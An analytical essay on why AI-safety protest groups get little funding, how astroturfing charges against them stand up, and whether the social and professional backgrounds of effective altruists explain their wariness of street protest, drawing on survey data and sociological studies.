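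Protest groups can more realistically hope for grants like those that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* announced in July. A platform called grantmaking.ai was offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each, for any project that might reduce existential risk from AI. A group could use one of these grants to hire a part-time organiser, but it would soon need to raise more money.

Supporters of protest see a double standard in these budgets too, with tens of millions of dollars for technical research but not even tens of thousands for demonstrations. The difference alone doesn't prove their point, because technical research needs expensive computers while a march relies mostly on volunteers' time. Funders may also worry about backlash and think that technical research is less likely to do harm if it fails. But AI research can backfire too, by helping companies build more capable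 systems, and funders support it despite that risk.

American law also discourages large foundations from funding some kinds of activism. A charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts, known as a 501(c)(3), may do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction, and a private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying. Both kinds of organization can generally hold marches and educate the public, so the law gives a foundation more reason to avoid funding a campaign for a particular bill than to avoid funding a rally.

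The groups' quarrels probably make fundraising harder. PauseAI and PauseAI US "split acrimoniously" in 2026, according to Scott Alexander. In the September thread, he took PauseAI's side and called the American leaders "hostile and annoying" but "not monsters". He still suggested that Americans consider joining them. A donor who has to choose between two organisations with nearly the same name and the same goal may well decide to wait.

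### The case for more money

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) makes the fullest argument that funders have been wrong about activism. Vael Gates, who founded the group Humans in Control and used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, thinks the time left to slow AI down is probably short, and that grassroots groups of both legal kinds have had very little money compared with the rest of AI safety. Groups used to scarcity also become timid and pass up chances they might otherwise have taken, so their small budgets partly explain their modest results.

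Gates wants money to arrive within weeks rather than months, because donors need time to move it and groups need time to turn it into useful work. These delays are a good reason to decide quickly, but they also mean that a group that has to hire, train and organise people may not be ready before a brief opportunity passes. Some campaigners would build up many small groups well in advance, so that they can act when AI companies are weak, such as after a crash in their share prices.

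Gates says at the top of the post that most of the descriptions of groups came from the groups themselves and that nobody independently checked their claims. The post is therefore useful to donors as a directory, but not as an evaluation. Gates's experience is a reason to listen but may also be a source of bias, because people who have worked for a cause tend to think it needs more money.

Alexander's September post gave nearly the opposite impression. He wrote that effective altruism has "lots of institutional money" and that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered. He made an exception for candidates and partisan groups that can't accept some of that money, and he listed PauseAI among the things to join. Gates says grassroots work isn't covered and few people realise this. Gates's claim is easier to check, and published budgets mostly support it. But they can't show that more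 money would produce results, because a group may be poor either because donors overlooked it or because they looked and weren't impressed.

Opinion at the centre of the movement is shifting towards Gates's on at least one point. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in the same month, argues that the general public could have even more influence over AI than the companies do. The careers charity, which sent many graduates to work at AI companies, is now suggesting what everyone else can do, starting with frank conversations with friends.

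New donors may matter more than existing donors changing their minds. Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers went public, and many of them care about AI safety. Anthropic's shares began trading six days before Gates's post, but employees usually have to wait months to sell, so little of this money is likely to arrive in the weeks Gates has in mind. Leicht also thinks Washington has too few AI safety groups to use the money well. He wants donors to build a wider range of organisations instead of giving everything to the few that exist.

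### Is Irreplaceable a front?

More money will bring more accusations about where it comes from. In Fortune (2025), David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide campaign of "propaganda money". He pointed to polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that this is very weak evidence of one foundation's influence. American concern also rose fastest in the months after ChatGPT's release, and Open Philanthropy was hardly responsible for that release.

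Irreplaceable faces the more specific charge of astroturfing, which PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes as "hiding the sponsor" of a campaign. The aim is usually to make the campaign look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The charge therefore raises two questions, whether somebody is concealing who pays and whether the supporters are real.

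Critics have a point about Irreplaceable's funding, because a group that wants the public to have a say in AI is in a weak position to withhold its donors' names from the public. Its website mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund but names no donors, and Protos found it offering organisers $2,000 a week. Unions and climate groups have paid organisers for decades, so the pay isn't suspicious in itself. Keeping donors anonymous is also legal, and common on both sides of the AI debate. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action, which supports AI safety laws, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political funds, and that the industry-friendly Build American AI doesn't name its donors either.

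The evidence that the supporters are fake is much weaker. Irreplaceable didn't hide its part in the October walkout. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) named it beforehand as the national sponsor and a separate group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, as the sponsor of the Boston event. At Florida A&M University, WTXL found students organising with Dream Defenders, a racial justice group that began in Florida in 2012, well before Irreplaceable existed. A donor can pay for leaflets and organisers, but one of these students complained about software that rejects job applicants before a human recruiter sees them, and that complaint sounds like her own.

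Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation among American conservatives, has faced a similar accusation. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter fiercely hostile to effective altruism, reported that the people who incorporated Humans First had day jobs at the Center for AI Safety, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Irreplaceable reportedly originated at the Center too. If both accounts are right, the Center helped start one campaign aimed at the right and another that appeals mostly to the left. Lobbies often do this, and it doesn't make either group's members insincere, but people may want to know about it before they join.

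Protest groups make the same charge against the industry. PauseAI publicised an investigation by Model Republic, which alleged that a website called Acutus had published attacks on AI safety groups under the name of a journalist who doesn't exist, and that OpenAI was the likely backer. PauseAI was one of the groups attacked, so it had a motive to spread the story, and OpenAI's involvement is unproven. The allegation is more serious than the one against Irreplaceable because it involves an invented person, whereas Irreplaceable's organisers and students are real.

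## Do social background and professional training shape attitudes to protest?

Some supporters of protest think that effective altruists avoid it more because of their backgrounds than because of their arguments against it. Many went to famous universities, studied technical subjects and have friends at the AI companies, and a street protest can look simplistic and undignified to people who prize careful reasoning. Sociologists have studied who protests for decades, and some of their findings fit this explanation, but several don't.

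### Who effective altruists are

The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31. About 69% were men and 75% were white. Among those who named a university, almost 80% had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and nearly 30% one in the top 25. About 57% worked full-time. 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 4.5% on the right.

*EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) is the best guide to what effective altruists studied. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects, economics came third and philosophy fifth. About 81% of respondents favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. People who hold this view will want to know whether a march works before they join it. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, complained to Transformer that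 people in the field seldom do anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will be effective.

Class is harder to measure, but in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.2% of respondents said they were the first generation of their family to attend university. The share was 20.5% among those living in Britain and 11.5% among those living in the United States. In 2011–12, 33% of American students had parents who hadn't attended college. But at Harvard the share is only about 15%, so the low American figure may mainly reflect which universities effective altruists went to.

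In the same survey, only a small minority said that money or insecure work had often or always been a major worry in their childhoods. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers partly reflect how anxious people are, and that no survey of the general public had asked the same question. The published results for 2024 give no figures for income or wealth. Effective altruists probably had more comfortable childhoods than most people, but the size of the difference is unknown.

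Nobody knows how well the survey represents the movement, either. People loosely involved are less likely to fill it in, and they may feel differently about protest from those who have built careers in effective altruism.

### Who turns up

Sociologists use the term biographical availability for freedom from commitments, such as a job or children, that make protest harder or riskier. The sociologist Doug McAdam made the idea well known in the 1980s with a study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. He compared the application forms of 720 volunteers who went with those of 241 who withdrew. He found that those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other participants.

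All 961 had cared enough to apply, so strong beliefs can't explain the difference between the two groups. McAdam argued that beliefs make people willing to take part in something dangerous, and that experience and friends then get them to go through with it. His sample can't show much about the effect of jobs and children, because nearly all the applicants were students. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism*, a study of Americans who opposed their government's Central America policy in the 1980s, also found that personal ties mattered but cast doubt on whether biographical availability did.

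Effective altruists are less available to protest than they used to be. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of survey respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, and full-time employees rose from 48.6% to 56.7%. But someone with an office job can attend a lawful march on a Saturday with little difficulty. Effective altruists also accept a lot of inconvenience for their beliefs. About 46% of the 2024 respondents were vegan or vegetarian, and many give away a tenth of their income.

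McAdam's findings about friends and experience look more useful here. Someone whose friends are going to a march has company and a reason not to back out. An effective altruist in San Francisco may know more Anthropic employees than people who protest outside the company's office. If few effective altruists have protested before, most also lack the experience that made McAdam's volunteers more likely to go. On this account, their absence is partly self-perpetuating, and it could change quickly if a few well-liked people started marching.

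### Why privilege isn't enough

The Freedom Summer volunteers were a privileged group. More than 1,000 people went to Mississippi, most of them white students from the North, according to the Publishers Weekly review of McAdam's *Freedom Summer*. Local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days, and dozens more endured beatings and arrests. Comfortable backgrounds didn't stop these students from taking far greater risks than anyone takes by marching past OpenAI, and may have helped by leaving them free to spend a summer without pay.

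Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) was similar. In *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968), the sociologist Frank Parkin found that its support came mainly from what M.B. (1968), in *Book Review*, calls the "educated middle class". Parkin surveyed several hundred members from 42 branches, and Sedgwick (1968), in *They're Talking About Me*, pointed out that only 44 were workers. CND's membership may have been different at its peak, since Parkin collected his data in 1965 and 1966, when it had shrunk to what Sedgwick called "hardly more than a rump". Even so, Parkin found that educated and fairly secure people kept a protest movement going.

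People with more schooling generally protest more. Fuchs compared surveys from 15 countries between 1981 and 1997 and found that the "new knowledge and service class" was the most active in protest. Most effective altruists are young, left-leaning graduates, roughly the people a sociologist would expect to find on a march.

Privilege also doesn't distinguish people who protest about AI from those who don't. The San Francisco marchers of March 2026 were mostly white men, and the leaders of PauseAI and Stop the AI Race came from finance and AI research. If people on both sides have similar backgrounds, their different attitudes to protest must come mostly from something else.

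### What kind of professional?

A more promising explanation is the kind of work educated people do. In 1989 the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi used Dutch survey data to study support for the "new social movements", which campaigned for peace, the environment and women's rights. He found that, within the new middle class, social and cultural specialists such as teachers, social workers, doctors and artists supported these movements more than people who managed organisations or ran their technical systems. Kriesi thought that professionals who deal with clients were defending their independence from managers and planners, whose power came from the organisations they ran.

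Eggert and Giugni (2012) place both social and cultural specialists and managers among society's "winners", so poverty does not explain this division. Dutch surveys of 32,700 people between 1970 and 2000 also show that social and cultural specialists differed politically from the rest of the middle class.

Kriesi's finding suggests that effective altruism, a movement full of programmers and mathematicians, will produce fewer marchers than a movement full of teachers and social workers. The difference may come from education rather than the jobs themselves. In *The sources of political orientations in post-industrial society*, Van de Werfhorst and de Graaf found that education predicted Dutch people's views on cultural issues better than class did, while class mattered more for economic issues. They suggest that social and cultural specialists may differ from the other half of the middle class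 because they have more education, often in subjects that deal with people.

Parkin had offered another answer. He noticed that CND's middle-class members clustered in the welfare and creative professions and that few worked in business. He thought radicals chose welfare and creative work because they could do it without compromising their values. If he was right, radical teachers already held their views when they chose the job, and people who were content with the way things were went into business.

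AI protest doesn't fit Kriesi's pattern neatly. The specialists he studied opposed nuclear missiles and motorways, which engineers and planners mostly supported. Many of the people most frightened of AI build it or used to build it, so the usual link between technical work and trust in a technology is weaker for AI. Several of the protest groups' founders had technical careers. None of these studies can show whether teachers and nurses who fear extinction from AI are more willing to march than programmers who fear it equally, because all of them are about other causes.

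### Does training make people less concerned?

The sociologist Erin Cech tested whether engineering courses change students' values. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she followed more than 300 students who entered engineering programmes at four American colleges in 2003. They answered surveys during their degrees and again about 18 months after graduating. She asked how important they found their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness.

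The students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their education. This concern was related to how much their programmes emphasised public welfare. Cech blames a professional culture that treats social questions as separate from "real" engineering and political questions as a source of bias.

Because Cech followed the same people over time, her result can't be explained only by unconcerned students choosing engineering. But students in general may become less idealistic between 18 and 23. To isolate the effect of an engineering course, a researcher would need a comparison:

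effect of engineering training = change among engineering students − change among similar students in other subjects

Cech followed engineering students without a matched group of, for example, history students, so her study can't separate the effect of the course from that of growing up. If concern fell by ten points among engineering students and by seven among history students, the engineering course would account for only three of the ten points.

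Cech's findings are also about concern for the public rather than protest. People who work on AI safety usually chose the field because they worry about what AI will do to the public, and many gave up better-paid work for it, so they are the engineers her result describes least well. If their training affects their attitudes to protest, it probably does so by making them suspicious of methods whose effects they can't measure.

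Some evidence suggests that AI safety research relies heavily on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a test. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

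Silva calls the AI safety community "insular" and traces its neglect of racism to its intellectual roots. But the gap between 11% and 78% is partly a result of the definitions. Silva classed research on discrimination and lost privacy as ethics, and research on misalignment and misuse as safety, so safety papers were bound to mention discrimination and lost privacy less often. The figure for automated metrics depends less on this choice. Researchers who spend their working week comparing test scores may well find it strange to spend time on protest, which produces no score. This is a guess about psychology, though, and Silva didn't ask anyone about protest.

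### Scientists and the climate

Scientists in climate research and other fields are the closest comparison, because they also know of a danger that governments have been slow to address. *Climate change engagement of scientists* (Dablander et al., 2024) surveyed 9,220 scientists from all disciplines in 115 countries. Most were very worried about climate change. About 23% had joined a legal climate protest, and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience.

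Those are high figures for people trained to be cautious, though scientists who cared about the climate were probably more likely to respond. If the figure for lawful protest held for effective altruists and AI, about 480 of the 2,078 people in the 2024 survey would have marched, more than the whole London crowd of February 2026. But the comparison favors the climate movement, because scientists have had many years to join climate marches, some of them enormous and often near their universities, while most effective altruists have never lived near an AI protest.

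Dablander and his co-authors divide the obstacles into two steps. Scientists must first become willing to act, which may mean overcoming doubts about whether activism works or whether it is their job. They must then find the time, meet a group and accept the risks. Scientists who doubt that marches work need evidence, while those who already want to go may only need an invitation.

Samuel Finnerty and his co-authors surveyed 329 scientists in 41 countries for *Scientists' identities shape engagement with environmental activism* (2024). Those who saw activism as part of their identity did more of it. Scientists with the same training could still disagree about activism, because some felt that their knowledge gave them a duty to act and others feared that activism would make them look biased.

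The survey can't show whether scientists join marches because they see themselves as activists or begin to see themselves that way after enjoying a march. Charlie Harrison, who studied earlier campaigns against technologies, suspects that self-image also holds back many effective altruists, who wonder whether protesting is what serious effective altruists do. He admits that he didn't think much about effectiveness before his first protest.

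### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and his co-authors tested whether scientists are right to fear that advocacy makes them look biased. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson. In the mildest, Wilson reported a research finding. In three others he discussed risks, weighed up possible solutions or called for action in general terms. In the two strongest he backed a particular policy, either limiting carbon emissions from coal power stations or building more nuclear ones.

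In the experiment, Wilson lost credibility only when his Facebook post called for nuclear power. People trusted him about as much when he demanded limits on coal as when he reported a finding, so the content of a demand seems to matter. The public has mostly been sympathetic to a pause in AI training, which suggests that a researcher could ask for one without losing much credibility. But the post was calm, and people might have trusted Wilson less if they had seen a photograph of him chained to a door.

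Two other studies found that advocacy can damage trust among people on the other side. In 2017 the political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed Americans before and after the March for Science, a set of rallies held while Donald Trump was proposing cuts to research. Liberals felt warmer towards scientists afterwards and conservatives felt cooler. Floyd Zhang (2023) ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans, some of whom read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden. Trump supporters who read this trusted *Nature* much less, and the endorsement did little to improve Biden supporters' trust.

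Endorsing a candidate is much more partisan than demanding a treaty, so AI safety groups that avoid endorsing politicians should run less of this risk, at least until one party adopts their cause. All three studies measured public opinion, but a researcher may care more about what a few dozen officials and colleagues think. An experiment with officials would be small but feasible.

### Friends at Anthropic

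Effective altruists have unusually close ties to the companies that protesters are trying to stop, especially Anthropic. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, describes Anthropic as "incubated" in effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

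These ties can affect judgement without anyone being dishonest. A person who has eaten dinner with Anthropic's researchers knows something most marchers don't, which is that the researchers are thoughtful and share her fears. But she also has reasons to avoid concluding that her friends are doing something terrible. Some effective altruists expect this problem to get worse as Anthropic's employees sell their shares and become donors. They fear that the new money will go to technical research and crowd out people who want to fight the company.

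The economist Karthik Tadepalli saw the effects of friendship at the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026. He thought it was well attended and energetic, but in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) he complained that the crowd was far too friendly to its target. One sign read "What did METR see?", a joke about a nonprofit that tests AI models, which passers-by were unlikely to understand. Another referred to Anthropic's earlier statement that it wouldn't push the frontier. When the crowd cheered a speaker who shouted "shut it down!", the speaker took the microphone again to explain that he meant recursive self-improvement (RSI).

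Tadepalli thinks a reporter would have taken all this for a family squabble. He quotes an interview by Michel Justen in which a man called Hu says of Anthropic's staff that "we actually like these people" and adds that well-meaning people often do harm. Tadepalli replies that having a friend at Anthropic doesn't make the company a friend.

He compares the rally with the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California, which he helped to organise. Most of the students he talked to liked their academic supervisors and worried that striking would hurt the relationship. The organisers explained that the dispute was with the university, without softening their demands, and the professors he spoke to understood.

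The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. The students wanted better treatment from the university, which their supervisors could support without giving anything up. Anthropic's researchers do the work that the protesters want to ban, and many would have to stop if the protest succeeded. That makes it harder to tell them that the protest isn't personal. The strikers could also withhold their labour, so they could rely less on anyone's goodwill.

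A softer tone may also have been sensible, because a sign quoting the company's own promise could do more than an insult to persuade staff to dissent. Tadepalli himself quotes evidence that some staff were listening. The journalist Jasmine Sun reported that employees had begun asking whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its rivals didn't, and that Dario Amodei told them to stop listening to outside activists. Amodei would have had little reason to say so if the activists had reached nobody. But a message for employees can be useless to the public, as with the METR joke, and one small rally may not be able to reach both.

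Work can hold people back even when friendship doesn't. Suppose that a programmer who joins a march runs a 1% risk of losing a future job offer worth $250,000 to her:

expected cost of marching = 1% × $250,000 = $2,500

A bartender who will never apply to an AI company doesn't risk losing a job offer there by protesting. The figures are invented, and AI companies may not care who marches, but someone who believes they do will act as though protesting would hurt their chances of being hired.

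### A petition suits professionals

The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" shows that people inside the industry will act together in public. About 1,200 people signed it, roughly four times as many as marched in London in February, and the signers came from a much smaller pool of people.

Petitions suit professionals. The wording can be careful and conditional, which appeals to people who dislike slogans, and the signers' expertise makes their names carry more weight than those of strangers. Signing takes a few minutes, and nobody has to leave work or be associated with other protesters' embarrassing signs. Signing in large numbers also protects them, because a company might quietly punish one critic but can't easily punish hundreds of people it would struggle to replace.

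In this case the signers needed little protection, since Amodei signed too. The July petition also asked governments to act, so signers could keep building AI while they waited. Google's employees risked more over Project Maven because they were opposing their own company's contract. The features that made the July petition easy to sign also made it easy for the companies to accept.

Its success is evidence against the idea that technical people simply dislike collective action. It suggests that the form of the action, and the effort or risk involved, matter a great deal. An organiser who wanted more from the same people could ask for slightly more demanding steps and see at what point they stop taking part.

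### Selection, training or cost?

Professional life could explain effective altruists' wariness of protest in three ways. People who already dislike protest may choose technical careers. Their training may change what they think. Or they may have no objection to protest but avoid it because it would offend colleagues, friends or future employers. All three would result in an absence of protesters outside Anthropic, so telling them apart requires evidence other than turnout.

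| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People are wary before they enter the field | Question applicants to AI safety courses before they start |
| Training | The same people grow warier over time | Question them every year, along with similar people in other fields |
| Cost | People are warier if they depend on AI companies | Compare people who share the same fears but have different employers and friends |

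In Parkin's account, radicals choose sympathetic professions rather than becoming radical through their training. Cech provides the best evidence that training does change attitudes, but she studied engineering students in the 2000s and didn't ask them about marches.

A few cases hint that professional risk affects who protests about AI. Many of PauseAI's staff and volunteers used to work in the industry, and Jacob Coxon began speaking at rallies after he had left it. Nate Soares, who spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026, is president of MIRI, which doesn't depend on AI companies for access or jobs. But people who leave a company are often those who disagreed with it most, so leaving may not have changed what they were willing to do. Professional risk also doesn't easily explain why many effective altruists who work on malaria or animal welfare, and have nothing to fear from Anthropic,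 don't march about AI. They may just care less about it.

No published survey appears to have directly measured any of these explanations for attitudes to AI protest. Harrison suggested in 2023 that someone should ask effective altruists why they don't protest. The EA Survey would be a good place for the question because it already covers careers, politics and diet, and its researchers can trace some respondents from one survey to the next. Among those they traced from 2022 to 2024, about 27% of respondents on the left had moved to the centre-left. The survey's left-wing share therefore fell at least partly because people changed their answers, and there was little sign that people on the left had dropped out faster than those in the centre.

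Two more survey questions would do much to help explain attitudes to protest: whether respondents have joined a protest about AI, and whether they would join one if nobody at work could find out. If many more people said yes to the second question than to the first, fear of consequences at work would be a likely reason they stay away. If hardly anyone said yes to either, selection or training would be a more likely explanation, or perhaps people have found the arguments against protest convincing.

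### Calls to recruit beyond specialists

Some people in AI safety have concluded that the field should recruit outsiders to march instead of waiting for its own members to do it. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's big mistakes, and their main complaints included theoretical arguments and insularity. Researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something had gone wrong.

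Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left for Humans First, told Transformer that organisers should start with the people AI harms most, because they will fight hardest. Transformer's examples include graduates struggling to find work and women humiliated by fake sexual images. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, while women made up only 26% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. In the Seismic poll, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy's recruits would therefore bring their own priorities, which he thinks AI safety should accept because it needs their votes.

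History only partly supports him. The white students who joined Freedom Summer weren't the people segregation harmed most, and the teachers in CND were no more likely than anyone else to die in a nuclear war. But the Mississippi campaign also depended on Black residents, who had far more at stake and stayed after the students went home. Outsiders with strong beliefs can start a movement, but it may not last without the people directly affected.

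John Sherman, who spent decades in television before he turned to AI risk, wants "an army of surrogates" to talk about AI in their own communities. Singh's Frame Fellowship gives video makers eight weeks of support to explain AI safety on sites such as TikTok. McAdam's findings suggest that people join movements through people they know, and most of the public doesn't know any AI safety researchers. Sherman and Singh are both trying to get around this problem.

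Specialists who do march have begun to notice how they sound to outsiders. After a rally outside the Massachusetts State House on 14 November 2026, Jason Fantl gathered eight AI safety researchers to try out chants. *Scoring AI safety rally chants* (Fantl and Riggs, 2026) reports that the participants shouted each one four to six times and scored it for ease, fun and message. They agreed that rally chants should drop technical terms like RSI (recursive self-improvement) so that outsiders could understand them.

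They kept singing "Ban RSI" to the tune of "YMCA" after the workshop, and one of them wrote two full verses. The group also realised that it should have scored how well outsiders would receive each chant. Eight researchers can't really judge that, so a panel of passers-by would have been better.

### Where a belief came from

Even if effective altruists disliked protest entirely because of their degrees, salaries and friends, protest might still be a bad idea. People can hold a true belief for a poor reason. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

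Scholars have treated protesters in the same way. Anderson (1989), in *In Their Own Words*, summarised Parkin's view of CND as "something of an emotional prop" for alienated, highly educated people. Parkin thought its middle-class members were mainly expressing their values rather than pursuing results. Sedgwick, who had marched with CND, replied that Parkin's own data didn't support this. He remarked that Parkin's description of members as "partially estranged from the normative order" meant only that they disagreed with several official positions. The members' psychology also couldn't show whether Britain should keep its missiles.

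The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give it. If effective altruists would be wary of protest whether or not it worked, their wariness is hardly evidence that it fails. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI protests do more harm than good, and then learns that an effective altruist opposes them. If that person's background gave him a 90% chance of being wary if protests were harmful and an 80% chance if they were helpful, the odds become:

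1 × (90% ÷ 80%) = 1.125

If someone's background would probably make him wary of protests whether they help or do harm, his wariness raises the probability that they do harm only from 50% to about 53%. It would rise to 75% if he were a more neutral judge, with a 90% chance of being wary of harmful protests and a 30% chance of being wary of helpful ones. A thousand people with the same training and the same friends don't provide much more evidence than one, because whatever misled the first would probably mislead the rest. Reports that rallies work are similarly weak evidence when they come from people who enjoy rallies.

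The probability rises in both cases, but only slightly in the first. Bias makes a person's opinion weaker evidence, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite. An effective altruist who worries that her friendships have distorted her view could ask what she would think of the same march outside a company where she knew nobody.
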